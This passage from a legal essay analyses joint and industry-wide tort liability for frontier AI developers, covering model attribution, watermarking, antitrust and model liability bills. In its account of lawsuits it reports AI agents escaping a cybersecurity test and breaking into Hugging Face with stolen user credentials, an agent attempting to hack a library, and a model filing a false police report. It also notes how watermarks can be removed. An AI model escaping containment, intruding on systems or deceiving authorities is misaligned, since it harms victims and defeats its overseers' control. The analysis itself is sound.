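If a statute required the check, the companies' failure to perform it would help the patient prove breach. Courts often treat a violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. The patient would still have to show that the companies acted together when they violated the statute.

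California's SB 53 does none of these things, because it lets the companies choose their own safeguards. It would therefore be a weak defense against a claim that they made that choice together. The California legislature also seems to have expected the ordinary duty of care to continue, since it wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

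### The arguments for and against group liability

One reason to treat frontier AI companies as a group is that there are few of them. Five or six American companies develop most of the leading models, well within the range Weinstein had in mind. Their experts meet, exchange warnings and write technical reports together. The companies know that criminals can switch models. If they all leave out the same affordable safeguard, a victim could fairly argue that only the group could have prevented the harm.

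The companies may also find it easier than most competitors to share the damages. Several AI developers depend on forum members such as Microsoft and Amazon for computing power, so they already have contracts they could use to divide the amount owed.

On the other side, the companies compete fiercely and their frameworks differ in important ways. They have not given the forum authority to decide what safeguards a model must have, and some important developers do not belong to it. Models also change every few months, so it may be hard to show that six companies made the same mistake at about the same time. Regulators are also taking over some decisions about safeguards, especially in Europe.

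A better defence than any of these is that nearly all the published agreements among AI companies commit them to extra precautions, such as testing a model or telling a competitor about a weakness. The children in *Chance*, by contrast, alleged that the explosives makers had agreed to leave out a warning. It would be odd to hold a company liable for harm caused by another's model because both had promised to be more careful.

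On what is publicly known, the case against joint control is clearly stronger. It would be much weaker if the companies' committee had considered a specific safeguard and rejected it for everyone, which outsiders cannot rule out because the forum does not publish its members' deliberations. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could also change the answer. If its members agreed to follow its testing standards and treated passing an inadequate test as all that any of them needed to do, they would have much more joint control over the risk than the forum's members appear to have now.

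### Vladeck's "common enterprise" proposal

Scholars have proposed joint liability for AI on other grounds. The best-known example, in Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014), is about driverless cars and long predates today's AI models. The paper describes a hypothetical car instructed to avoid hitting people at almost any cost. When a pedestrian steps in front of it, the car could swerve into a wall or brake hard, but it brakes gently and hits her, and engineers can find no defect to explain why. Under existing product liability law, she might have to prove that a better design was available, which would be extremely difficult and expensive.

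Vladeck proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for these rare accidents. The car's manufacturer could spread the cost over all its buyers, and both sides would avoid years of argument between experts. But the sensors and software might come from other companies, and Vladeck doubted that the manufacturer should always pay alone.

Vladeck's solution was to borrow the doctrine of "common enterprise", which belongs to the company-law meaning of enterprise liability. Courts use it to hold related companies liable for one another's acts, typically when they share owners, offices or bank accounts. Vladeck would have dropped the requirement that the companies operate jointly. They would only have to work towards the common end of building the car, and none of them would need to have done anything wrong. He acknowledged that this would be a "substantial deviation" from the doctrine.

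Like industry-wide liability, the proposal would make several companies jointly liable without proof of which was responsible. It differs in that the pedestrian knows which car hit her, and the companies she sues all contributed to that car. The equivalent for AI would be a claim against everyone behind one chatbot, such as the model's developer, a company that fine-tuned it and the business that offered it to the public. Rival developers do not build a product together. A court could hold them jointly liable under the proposal only by defining their common end as something like the progress of AI, which would include almost everyone in the industry.

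Two later proposals about cars use "enterprise" in yet another sense. Under "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", which the online law journal Jotwell reviewed, makers of highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund for everyone injured by such vehicles once these made up a quarter of the cars on the road. A 2019 article published by the Cato Institute proposed "automaker enterprise liability" for all cars, including those with human drivers. Both proposals would charge an industry for the accidents its products typically cause, whether or not the manufacturers had made any decisions together.

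## Whether the AI system that caused a harm can be identified

Industry-wide liability is for plaintiffs who cannot tell whose product hurt them, and few people who have sued over AI so far have been in that position.

### The defendants so far

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In 2024, she sued the start-up, its two founders and Google. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Google had hired the founders back weeks earlier in a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia's case has settled, and Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

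The bankruptcy may leave other injured users with claims against a company that cannot pay them in full. Industry-wide liability would not help them, because they know who made the chatbot. They would do better to sue another company that had a part in the product, as Garcia did with Google.

Families who have a record of the conversations can easily identify the AI product involved. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, and their case appears to be undecided. Other families have since sued in the same city. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia"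 and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT.

The same is true of the government suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed separate complaints against OpenAI on October 14. In a similar case against Google, the plaintiffs allege that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan how to kill herself, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). Under the *Hall* half of the 1972 ruling, none of these plaintiffs could make the rest of the industry share the liability.

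In November 2026 four nonprofits sued much of the industry, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies has a realistic plan to control its systems. But the nonprofits want a court order, not damages, so they don't have to prove whose system caused a particular injury. The incidents they describe can also be traced to a particular company's system. For example, OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, and Anthropic's Claude sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

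### The Hugging Face break-in

For a few days in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could not name the company behind an AI system that had attacked it. Autonomous agents had broken into some of its internal systems. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and used AI to reconstruct what had happened, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, stated that it did not know which model had powered the agents. It did not know whether this was a hosted model, which runs on computers that a company controls, or an open-weight model that the attacker was running independently.

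OpenAI, the developer, identified the agents that broke into Hugging Face as its own. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity inside its research systems on July 19, concluded the next day that it was probably connected to the break-in, and told Hugging Face. The agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The company announced this publicly on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown party, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

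If Hugging Face had sued on July 17, it would have been like the *Chance* children, who were injured but could not name the manufacturer responsible. By July 22 it was like the *Hall* families, who could. OpenAI held the evidence that identified the source of the harm, and other victims cannot rely on a developer to notice what its agents have done and admit it. Fifteen state attorneys general evidently had this evidence in mind in August, when they told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported.

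California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and that this is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

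A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is not a reason to make the other labs pay, because the agents were OpenAI's. A judge would probably see no benefit in adding Google to this case, just as Weinstein saw none in adding Du Pont to a case about a Hercules cap.

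### Company records

A company that hosts a model can record who used it, when, what they asked for and what the model produced. Someone with a copy of a malicious program or a scam message could ask each company to search its records for the same text. The victim may not have to accuse any AI company first, because American courts often let a plaintiff sue an unknown wrongdoer as "John Doe" and then demand records from businesses that may be able to identify him. A match would reveal the model even if the criminal had opened the account under a stolen name.

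Courts would probably expect a plaintiff to seek the companies' records before asking to shift the burden of proof, since she must show that she could not reasonably have identified the maker. But the search can fail. The company may have deleted the records or promised a business customer not to keep any. The criminal may have rewritten the text or assembled it from many small requests. If the criminal used an open-weight model on a private computer, no company will have a record of it.

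Such records would also make the burden shift work better for AI than for blasting caps. A cap maker could not examine a casing that no longer existed, but an AI company with complete records can search them and show that it found nothing. If five of six companies do this, the model came either from the sixth or from outside the group. The method puts a company that keeps few records to protect its users' privacy at a disadvantage, because it cannot clear itself and may have to pay for harm from a competitor's model.

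### Marks and identifiers

A developer can also mark its model's output so that it can be traced. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to split its vocabulary in half before choosing each word, and it favours words from one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

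In ordinary text, about half the words would be favoured ones. If the watermark raises this to 70 percent, a 200-word letter would contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary letters of that length would have at least 140 by chance. But a 20-word message with 14 favoured words is only weak evidence of the watermark, because about 6 percent of ordinary messages of that length have at least as many.

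Paraphrasing or translating the text weakens the watermark. A criminal running an open-weight model can switch it off. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that watermarking also works only if the provider chooses to use it.

Images and videos can carry a provenance record, which is a signed statement in the file of which program made it, but a screenshot does not copy that record. The equivalent for agents is an identifier that the agent presents to each website it visits, preferably with a digital signature that others cannot forge. An identifier would help when an honest customer's shopping agent makes an expensive mistake, but it would help much less when an agent is breaking in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials belonging to the platform's users, so the credentials pointed to those users instead of the attackers.

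### Statistical tests of authorship

Without records or marks, it may still be possible to tell from the text itself which model wrote it. Tests of the text have become very accurate for some developers' models but remain poor for others.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. They gave each text to a frontier model, without a list of candidates, and asked which model had written it. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 99.8 percent of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35 percent of those from the other eight labs. It identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The exact version matters less for industry-wide liability, where a plaintiff first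 needs to know the company.

The three best detectors wrongly attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models. Desai and colleagues think these models may have picked up Claude's style through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic has accused the developers of both models of distilling Claude.

This makes the 99.8 percent figure less useful in court than it sounds. Suppose a criminal was equally likely to have used Claude or Kimi K3, and the detector labels the text as Claude's. It labels nearly all Claude texts that way, but also at least 89 percent of Kimi K3 texts, so the chance that Claude wrote this one is at most 53 percent. If criminals use Kimi K3 twice as often as Claude, the chance falls to about 36 percent, and Anthropic should win under the ordinary rule.

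Ko and colleagues trained a program on about 150,000 texts to learn how each of five model families writes. Given a new text, the program calculates how probable each word would be under each family and selects the family that fits best overall. It limits how much any single word can count, so that a few odd words do not decide the result.

| What the program had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
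| Familiar model versions writing familiar kinds of text | 99.7% |
| Familiar versions, new kinds of text | 98.0% |
| New versions, familiar kinds of text | 84.3% |
| New versions, new kinds of text | 74.3% |

The last row most closely resembles a real investigation, because developers often release new versions and a criminal is unlikely to write the kind of text that researchers trained on. An accuracy of 74 percent is far better than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five families, but it is an average, and a judge would want to know the error rate for the kind of message in the case.

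The program also has to choose from a fixed list. When Ko and colleagues gave a version of it only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from, it attributed 85 percent of the texts by another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, to Claude. Claude Fable 5.2, which could name any lab, correctly named Kimi's developer for 77 percent of that model's texts. A fixed list is a serious problem for a plaintiff whose expert compares only the companies she has sued, because the test will attribute the text to one of them even if another company's model wrote it.

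Neither study tested malware, and both used unedited text from the models. Criminals edit what they use and have good reason to disguise it.

### Which victims are left without a name

Whether a victim can name the developer therefore depends mostly on who was using the model, and where it was running.

| Harm | What the victim usually has | Can the victim name the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user dangerous advice | The conversation | Almost always |
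| An agent breaks into a system during its developer's own tests | Traces of the attack | Yes, if the developer finds out and comes forward |
| A criminal uses a hosted model to write malware or scam messages | The code or the messages | Sometimes, through company records or the criminal's arrest |
| A criminal runs an altered open-weight model privately | The code or the messages | Rarely, unless police seize the computer |

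Industry-wide liability could matter in the cases in the last two rows. It fits the third row best, because a company that hosts a model controls the model's safeguards and has records it can use to clear itself.

The AI system is much harder to identify in the fourth row. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and none of the data left its systems. A criminal can also run an open-weight model privately without the developer ever knowing.

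Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The altered model may no longer write like the original, and even if an expert recognises it, the developer will blame whoever removed the safeguards. The plaintiff could answer, as Weinstein said of the cap makers, that a company must guard against misuse it can foresee. But she would then be arguing that releasing the weights was careless, which cannot apply to a company that has never released any.

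### An example with the threshold

In the earlier example of the hospital patient, investigators knew that the model behind the attack came from one of six companies. Suppose now that they know only that some AI model wrote the malicious software. The patient has sued the same six companies for $12 million, and she has to show that the model more likely than not came from one of them.

Her expert starts with hosted models, which handle 100 million programming requests a day. The six companies handle 65 million of them. By that count, there is a 65 percent chance that one of the six supplied the model, so the burden of proof shifts to them.

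The companies' expert points out that people also send 44 million requests a day to open-weight models that they run themselves. With those requests included, the six companies handle 65 million of 144 million daily requests, or about 45 percent. The burden of proof therefore stays with the patient, who recovers nothing.

She might reply that Meta and OpenAI, which are both defendants, released some of those open-weight models. If 15 million of the 44 million requests went to such models, the defendants' share rises to 80 out of 144, or about 56 percent. But those 15 million requests should not count here, because she accuses the companies of failing to link suspicious accounts, and an open-weight model on a private computer has no accounts to link.

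A bigger weakness of all these figures is that they measure ordinary programming requests, most of which are harmless, while the attacker wanted a model that would write malware. Suppose the same small fraction of requests is malicious for every model, but the defendants' models carry out 10 percent of the malicious ones, other hosted models 50 percent, and open-weight models 90 percent. Weighted by these rates, the defendants' 65 million requests count as 6.5 million, the other hosted models' 35 million as 17.5 million, and the open-weight models' 44 million as 39.6 million. The chance that a defendant supplied the model falls to about 10 percent.

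The correction can also raise the chance. Suppose the attack was too sophisticated for any open-weight model, and only a tenth of the other hosted use involved a capable enough model. The defendants then account for 6.5 million and everyone else for 1.75 million, which raises the chance to 79 percent.

| What the expert counts | Chance that one of the six supplied the model | Does the burden shift? |
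|---|---|---|
| Requests to hosted models | 65% | Yes |
| Requests to all models | 45% | No |
| Malicious requests that the models would carry out | 10% | No |
| The same, but only for models capable of this attack | 79% | Yes |

Criminals choose models for their weak safeguards, whereas a child did not choose a blasting cap for its lack of a warning. The third row still understates the effect of that choice because it assumes that criminals spread their requests across models in the same way as other users. Market shares can also miss a source completely. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, so that model's share of public use was zero.

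Differences in safeguards also create problems among the defendants. If two companies' models are used equally, but one carries out 1 percent of malicious requests and the other 10 percent, the second company is ten times as likely to have supplied the model. A plaintiff with that evidence might not need the burden shift at all, because there is a 91 percent chance that the second company was the source if nobody else could have been. A court might refuse to decide on statistics alone, but it would be strange to make the first company pay the whole $12 million when the best evidence is that its safeguards worked.

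### One unknown cause and many combined causes

In the discussion so far, a single unknown system caused the harm. A company with a 5 percent chance of having supplied that system caused either all of the patient's injury or, far more probably, none of it. But when many systems cause a harm together, a company responsible for 5 percent of the total certainly caused some of it.

Suppose AI agents from five companies try to renew prescriptions for their users one morning. Each company's agents send 20,000 requests to a pharmacy chain's server, which can handle 60,000. The server crashes under the 100,000 requests, and a man who cannot get his heart medicine suffers $1 million of harm. The server's records show which companies' agents were involved.

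The man knows every source, so he doesn't need a rule about unknown makers. His causation problem is that the server would still have received 80,000 requests and crashed even without any one company's agents, so each company can argue that its agents made no difference. If courts accepted that argument from every company, the man would recover nothing.

Courts could treat the companies like factories that pollute one stream, and hold each liable even though none caused the harm alone. According to the records, each company sent a fifth of the requests, so in a state that divides damages into separate shares, each would owe $200,000.

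The 50 percent threshold does not apply in such a case. If two of the five companies were bankrupt, the man could still recover $600,000 from the others in a state with separate shares, or the full $1 million in a state that kept joint and several liability. He also would not need to show that the companies jointly controlled the risk. But he would have to prove that each was careless, which may be difficult when 20,000 requests would have done no harm on their own.

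Interacting agents can also cause harm in sequence. One company's agent might find a stolen password and post it online, and another company's agent might use it to break in. Because both agents contributed, the victim can sue both companies under ordinary rules if investigators can identify the agents. The Hugging Face case was simpler because the many agents that took part and passed information to one another all belonged to OpenAI. Nobody had to work out which agent had done what before naming the company responsible.

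A plaintiff would have the hardest case if many agents contributed to the harm and nobody recorded whose they were. She would have to show that each company she sued had probably contributed something, and a large market share would be weak evidence of that. Industry-wide liability would be an imperfect solution, because Weinstein designed its shift in the burden of proof for a child injured by one cap from one maker.

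## Effects on safety cooperation, and statutory alternatives

After reading the blasting caps opinion, a cautious lawyer might advise an AI company to stay out of the industry forum, send its competitors no warnings and never put a shared safety standard in writing. A plaintiff would use membership lists, warnings and committee minutes to prove joint control of a risk. If every company took this advice, the public could lose more than injured people gained from industry-wide liability, because one warning about a jailbreak can protect the users of six companies' models.

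Weinstein replied that joint liability lets courts review an industry's safety decisions, organised or not, and does not punish joint institutions. How much this should reassure a company depends on what a court accepts as proof of joint control.

If following the industry's custom is enough to make a company liable, staying out of the forum gives it no protection. The company still sells a model with the same safeguards as everyone else's, and it no longer receives the forum's warnings. If the plaintiff must prove an agreement, staying out helps a company that does decide alone. If the plaintiff must prove that the companies delegated safety work to a trade association, as the combined "enterprise liability" test requires, staying out is close to a complete defence.

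Weinstein's reply is therefore most convincing for the industry-wide standard, which is the route with the least legal support. The delegation requirement narrows the theory but also favours the companies that have organised least.

The deterrent is probably weak in practice, because no court appears to have made an industry pay under the theory. Ordinary negligence law also gives companies a reason to join. If an outsider's model caused harm through a weakness that its competitors had learned about and fixed, the outsider would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

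Courts could weaken the deterrent further by separating shared information from joint decisions, as two courts did in the DES cases. American evidence law already treats repairs in a comparable way. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using shared warnings to prove joint control, while still letting them use minutes that show a committee rejected a safeguard. But committees worried about their minutes might then avoid discussing safeguards at all.

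### How other trades responded to liability

The National Spa and Pool Institute, a swimming pool trade association, published voluntary safety standards from 1959. The standards set minimum dimensions for one type of pool and named the type of diving board to use with it. Biddle, Green and colleagues report in *Industry Standards As a Source Of Liability For Trade Associations* that in 1974 a consultant told the institute that the water in such a pool might not slow a diver enough to prevent a dangerous impact with the bottom. The institute had received few reports of injuries and kept the standard. It published a brochure that taught divers to steer upwards.

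In 1991 Shawn Meneely, aged 16, dived from an approved board into a pool of this type and broke his neck. In 2000 a Washington State appeals court held that the institute owed divers a duty of care because manufacturers relied on its standards. The court also held that the institute had failed to warn divers. The institute filed for bankruptcy in August 2002, at least partly because of similar suits.

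Courts have disagreed about when an association owes such a duty. In 1987 a New Jersey court found that the same institute owed none because it could not force its members to comply. In 1990 Alabama's highest court considered that lack of control irrelevant. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held an association of blood banks liable to a patient, in part because the association had dominated its industry's safety standards for years and had sought that role.

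These associations were liable for their own carelessness, and none of the rulings made one member pay for another's product. Such rulings may be a more realistic worry for AI companies than industry-wide liability. The Frontier Model Forum apparently cannot enforce its advice, so it looks more like the pool institute as the New Jersey court saw it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would look more like the blood banks' association if it specified tests and accredited auditors.

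The chemical industry instead uses its Responsible Care programme to commit companies to broad aims, such as preventing pollution, and tells them that there are no "right" answers about how to achieve them. When an injured person argued that Dow Chemical had broken these standards, a federal appeals court replied in 1999 that the language "paints with a broad brush" and contained few recognisable standards. Biddle and colleagues, writing as lawyers for businesses, therefore recommend that associations offer general guidance, leave each member to use its own judgement, and preferably avoid the word "standards".

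This is good evidence that liability makes lawyers recommend vagueness, and that vagueness works in court. It is weaker evidence that the public ends up less safe, since it does not show how many associations took the advice or whether accidents rose. The pool trade reorganised under a new name and kept publishing standards, and the explosives makers' association still publishes safety recommendations. Some of the deterrence is also desirable. It would have been good if fear of a lawsuit had made the pool institute withdraw a dangerous combination of pool and diving board.

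The forum usually describes options without setting a common limit. This is consistent with the lawyers' advice, but it may also be because the members disagree about the limit or worry about antitrust law.

### Antitrust law

An agreement to leave out a precaution can violate antitrust law. The children in the blasting caps litigation alleged such a violation in 1969, but too late for the court to consider it. In the same year, the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting to the conspiracy. If competitors agree not to offer a safer product, customers lose a choice that competition might have given them, so antitrust law and industry-wide liability both discourage such agreements.

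Tort law and antitrust law diverge when companies agree to be safer. Under antitrust law, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that joint testing or sharing incident reports would probably be lawful, but that an agreement to pause development could look like a restriction on output, a classic antitrust violation.

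A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. If AI companies agreed not to release a model for six months because racing to release it is unsafe, their justification would be close to the one the court rejected.

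The risk is now real. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

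There is better evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation than that tort law does. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". But both sources have an interest, since Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from clearer protection, and the article was written by people who had helped to shape a bill to provide it.

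Companies have little federal guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July 2026 that they were still working on new ones. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months. A statute on joint research guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law nevertheless leaves companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

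### A proposed antitrust exemption

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with a matching bill in the House. The bill follows a 2015 statute that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. It covers six categories of AI risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of the ability to oversee or switch off a system, and theft or distillation by four named countries. It would let companies share information about these risks, help one another reduce them, and coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model.

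A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop any joint action likely to make the risks worse. An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta proposed as an amendment and the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its protection for sharing information.

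Some senators then tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the exemption to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

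In November, most of a panel of antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the two agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The panel disagreed mainly about whether existing law was enough without guidance. Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption.

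An exemption of this kind would not protect companies from tort claims, and it could remove one of their defenses. In the earlier example of misuse by criminals, a safeguard was worth its cost only if all six companies adopted it. If antitrust law forbade them to agree on it, they could argue that they had no joint capacity to reduce the risk. This argument would be fairly strong for a joint pause but weak for a technical check on suspicious accounts, which limits neither prices nor output. The companies could no longer make the argument once Congress had allowed them to coordinate on the risk.

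### Lobbying as evidence

Weinstein listed legislative lobbying among the facts that bear on joint control, but the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. In a 1961 case about a railway campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, the Supreme Court held that companies do not break antitrust law by jointly seeking legislation, even when they aim to hurt competitors. Courts have since extended this protection to many tort claims. Asking Congress to reject a bill on warning labels therefore cannot itself make an industry liable.

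The protection for lobbying limits a company's liability more than it limits the evidence a jury can hear. In 1965 the Supreme Court said that a judge may still admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose and character of other conduct and is not unduly prejudicial. The explosives makers' joint reply to Congressman Young could help prove that they knew about the proposed labels and had discussed them together. The plaintiffs would still need to prove a decision about the caps themselves.

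Lobbying a private body receives less protection than lobbying the government. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a private fire-safety association to vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many governments adopt. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as petitioning the government. On that reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum's comments to the White House are largely protected, but a vote inside a private AI standards authority to omit a test probably would not be, even if a state later copied the standard into law.

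### Shared residual liability

A legislature could avoid the argument about joint control by passing a statute that makes AI companies liable for harm caused by one another. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, all the others must cover the rest.

The model is the state insurance guaranty association. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI needs something similar because no single company could pay for the worst disasters. By one estimate, the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to guard against damage beyond that amount.

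Victims would first have to prove their claim against the company that caused the harm, under the applicable tort law. They would not have to prove that any of the other companies had been careless or had agreed to anything. Each of the other companies would then pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated by a formula from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose a company causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Four other companies, with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, would cover the remaining $200 billion by paying $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion respectively. Because they could owe such large sums, Friedman expects the companies to monitor one another, share safety tools and perhaps set up a joint insurance fund with minimum standards for its members. The statute could include an antitrust exemption for this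 cooperation.

The main objection Friedman considers is that a company may take more risks if its competitors will pay for part of the damage. Friedman replies that the competitors would pay nothing until the company at fault had spent everything it had. Its owners would lose no less than they do today, and any damage it could not pay for would fall on companies that might be able to prevent it, rather than on the victims. Friedman admits that bankrupting the company might be unwise if it were close to an important safety advance, and suggests a fixed threshold or loans as alternatives, though these would weaken the reply.

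A harder problem is that the suggested formula mostly measures company size. A large company with excellent safeguards could owe far more than a small reckless one, and improving its safeguards would not reduce its share. A better formula would include the results of safety tests, but the tests would have to be ones that companies could not game. The companies would also need a way to pressure a competitor that refused to cooperate, and the proposal gives them only persuasion and contracts. Liability for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 might also bankrupt all of them.

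### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published model bills for state legislatures. Two would impose joint and several liability. The first, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would treat developing and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous activities, a category that traditionally includes blasting. Developers would be liable without proof of fault or a defect.

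The act defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A victim would have to prove that a frontier model caused such harm and that the defendant belonged to that model's "chain of development". The chain includes whoever trained the original model and whoever later enhanced it or released its weights, if they count as frontier developers. The victim could collect full damages from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

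One objection is that a developer could have to pay for harm resulting from someone else's changes to its model. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, and a small firm removes the safeguards and sells the modified model to terrorists. The small firm has never trained a model above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would not cover it, although other laws might. The original developer would owe the full damages. The bill's rationale is that only developers can make the models safe and that victims cannot absorb or insure against losses of this size. It also limits liability for released weights to reasonably foreseeable harm within five years.

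That answer is less persuasive for distillation, which the bill lists as one way a model can derive from another. Read literally, the bill could put Anthropic in the chain if a foreign company secretly trained its model on Claude's outputs and that model caused a disaster. Anthropic might also be the only member of the chain an American court could reach. It would have to argue that its contribution was too remote.

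The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no minimum level of harm but requires more proof. The victim must show that a frontier model was defective and that the defendant's conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. Developers, distributors, and businesses that use the model or offer it to others can all be liable. A clinic that installed a defective chatbot might have to pay a patient's entire damages, even though, according to the bill's own findings, such businesses can do little to test a model. The clinic could seek contribution from the developer, and the bill would cancel any contract that required the clinic to reimburse the developer instead.

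Following industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim, which puts the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* into a statute. Developers would also have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them when deciding whether a model was defective. The clause does not let a court draw the same inference about whose model was involved, but a small change would allow this and help victims who cannot name a developer.

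### Certification in exchange for protection

Other proposals would reduce liability for companies that meet an approved standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be optional and would require a higher standard of care than usual, but in return it would protect a company from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball adds that such a body could pass safety information between companies that antitrust law discourages from talking directly.

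Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, has promoted a similar plan. According to MeriTalk, Fathom's chief strategy officer, Andrew Freedman, described a version in which certification would count in a negligence case as proof that the company had met the standard of care. He argued that lawsuits are a poor guardrail because a jury may have to decide years later what a developer should have foreseen.

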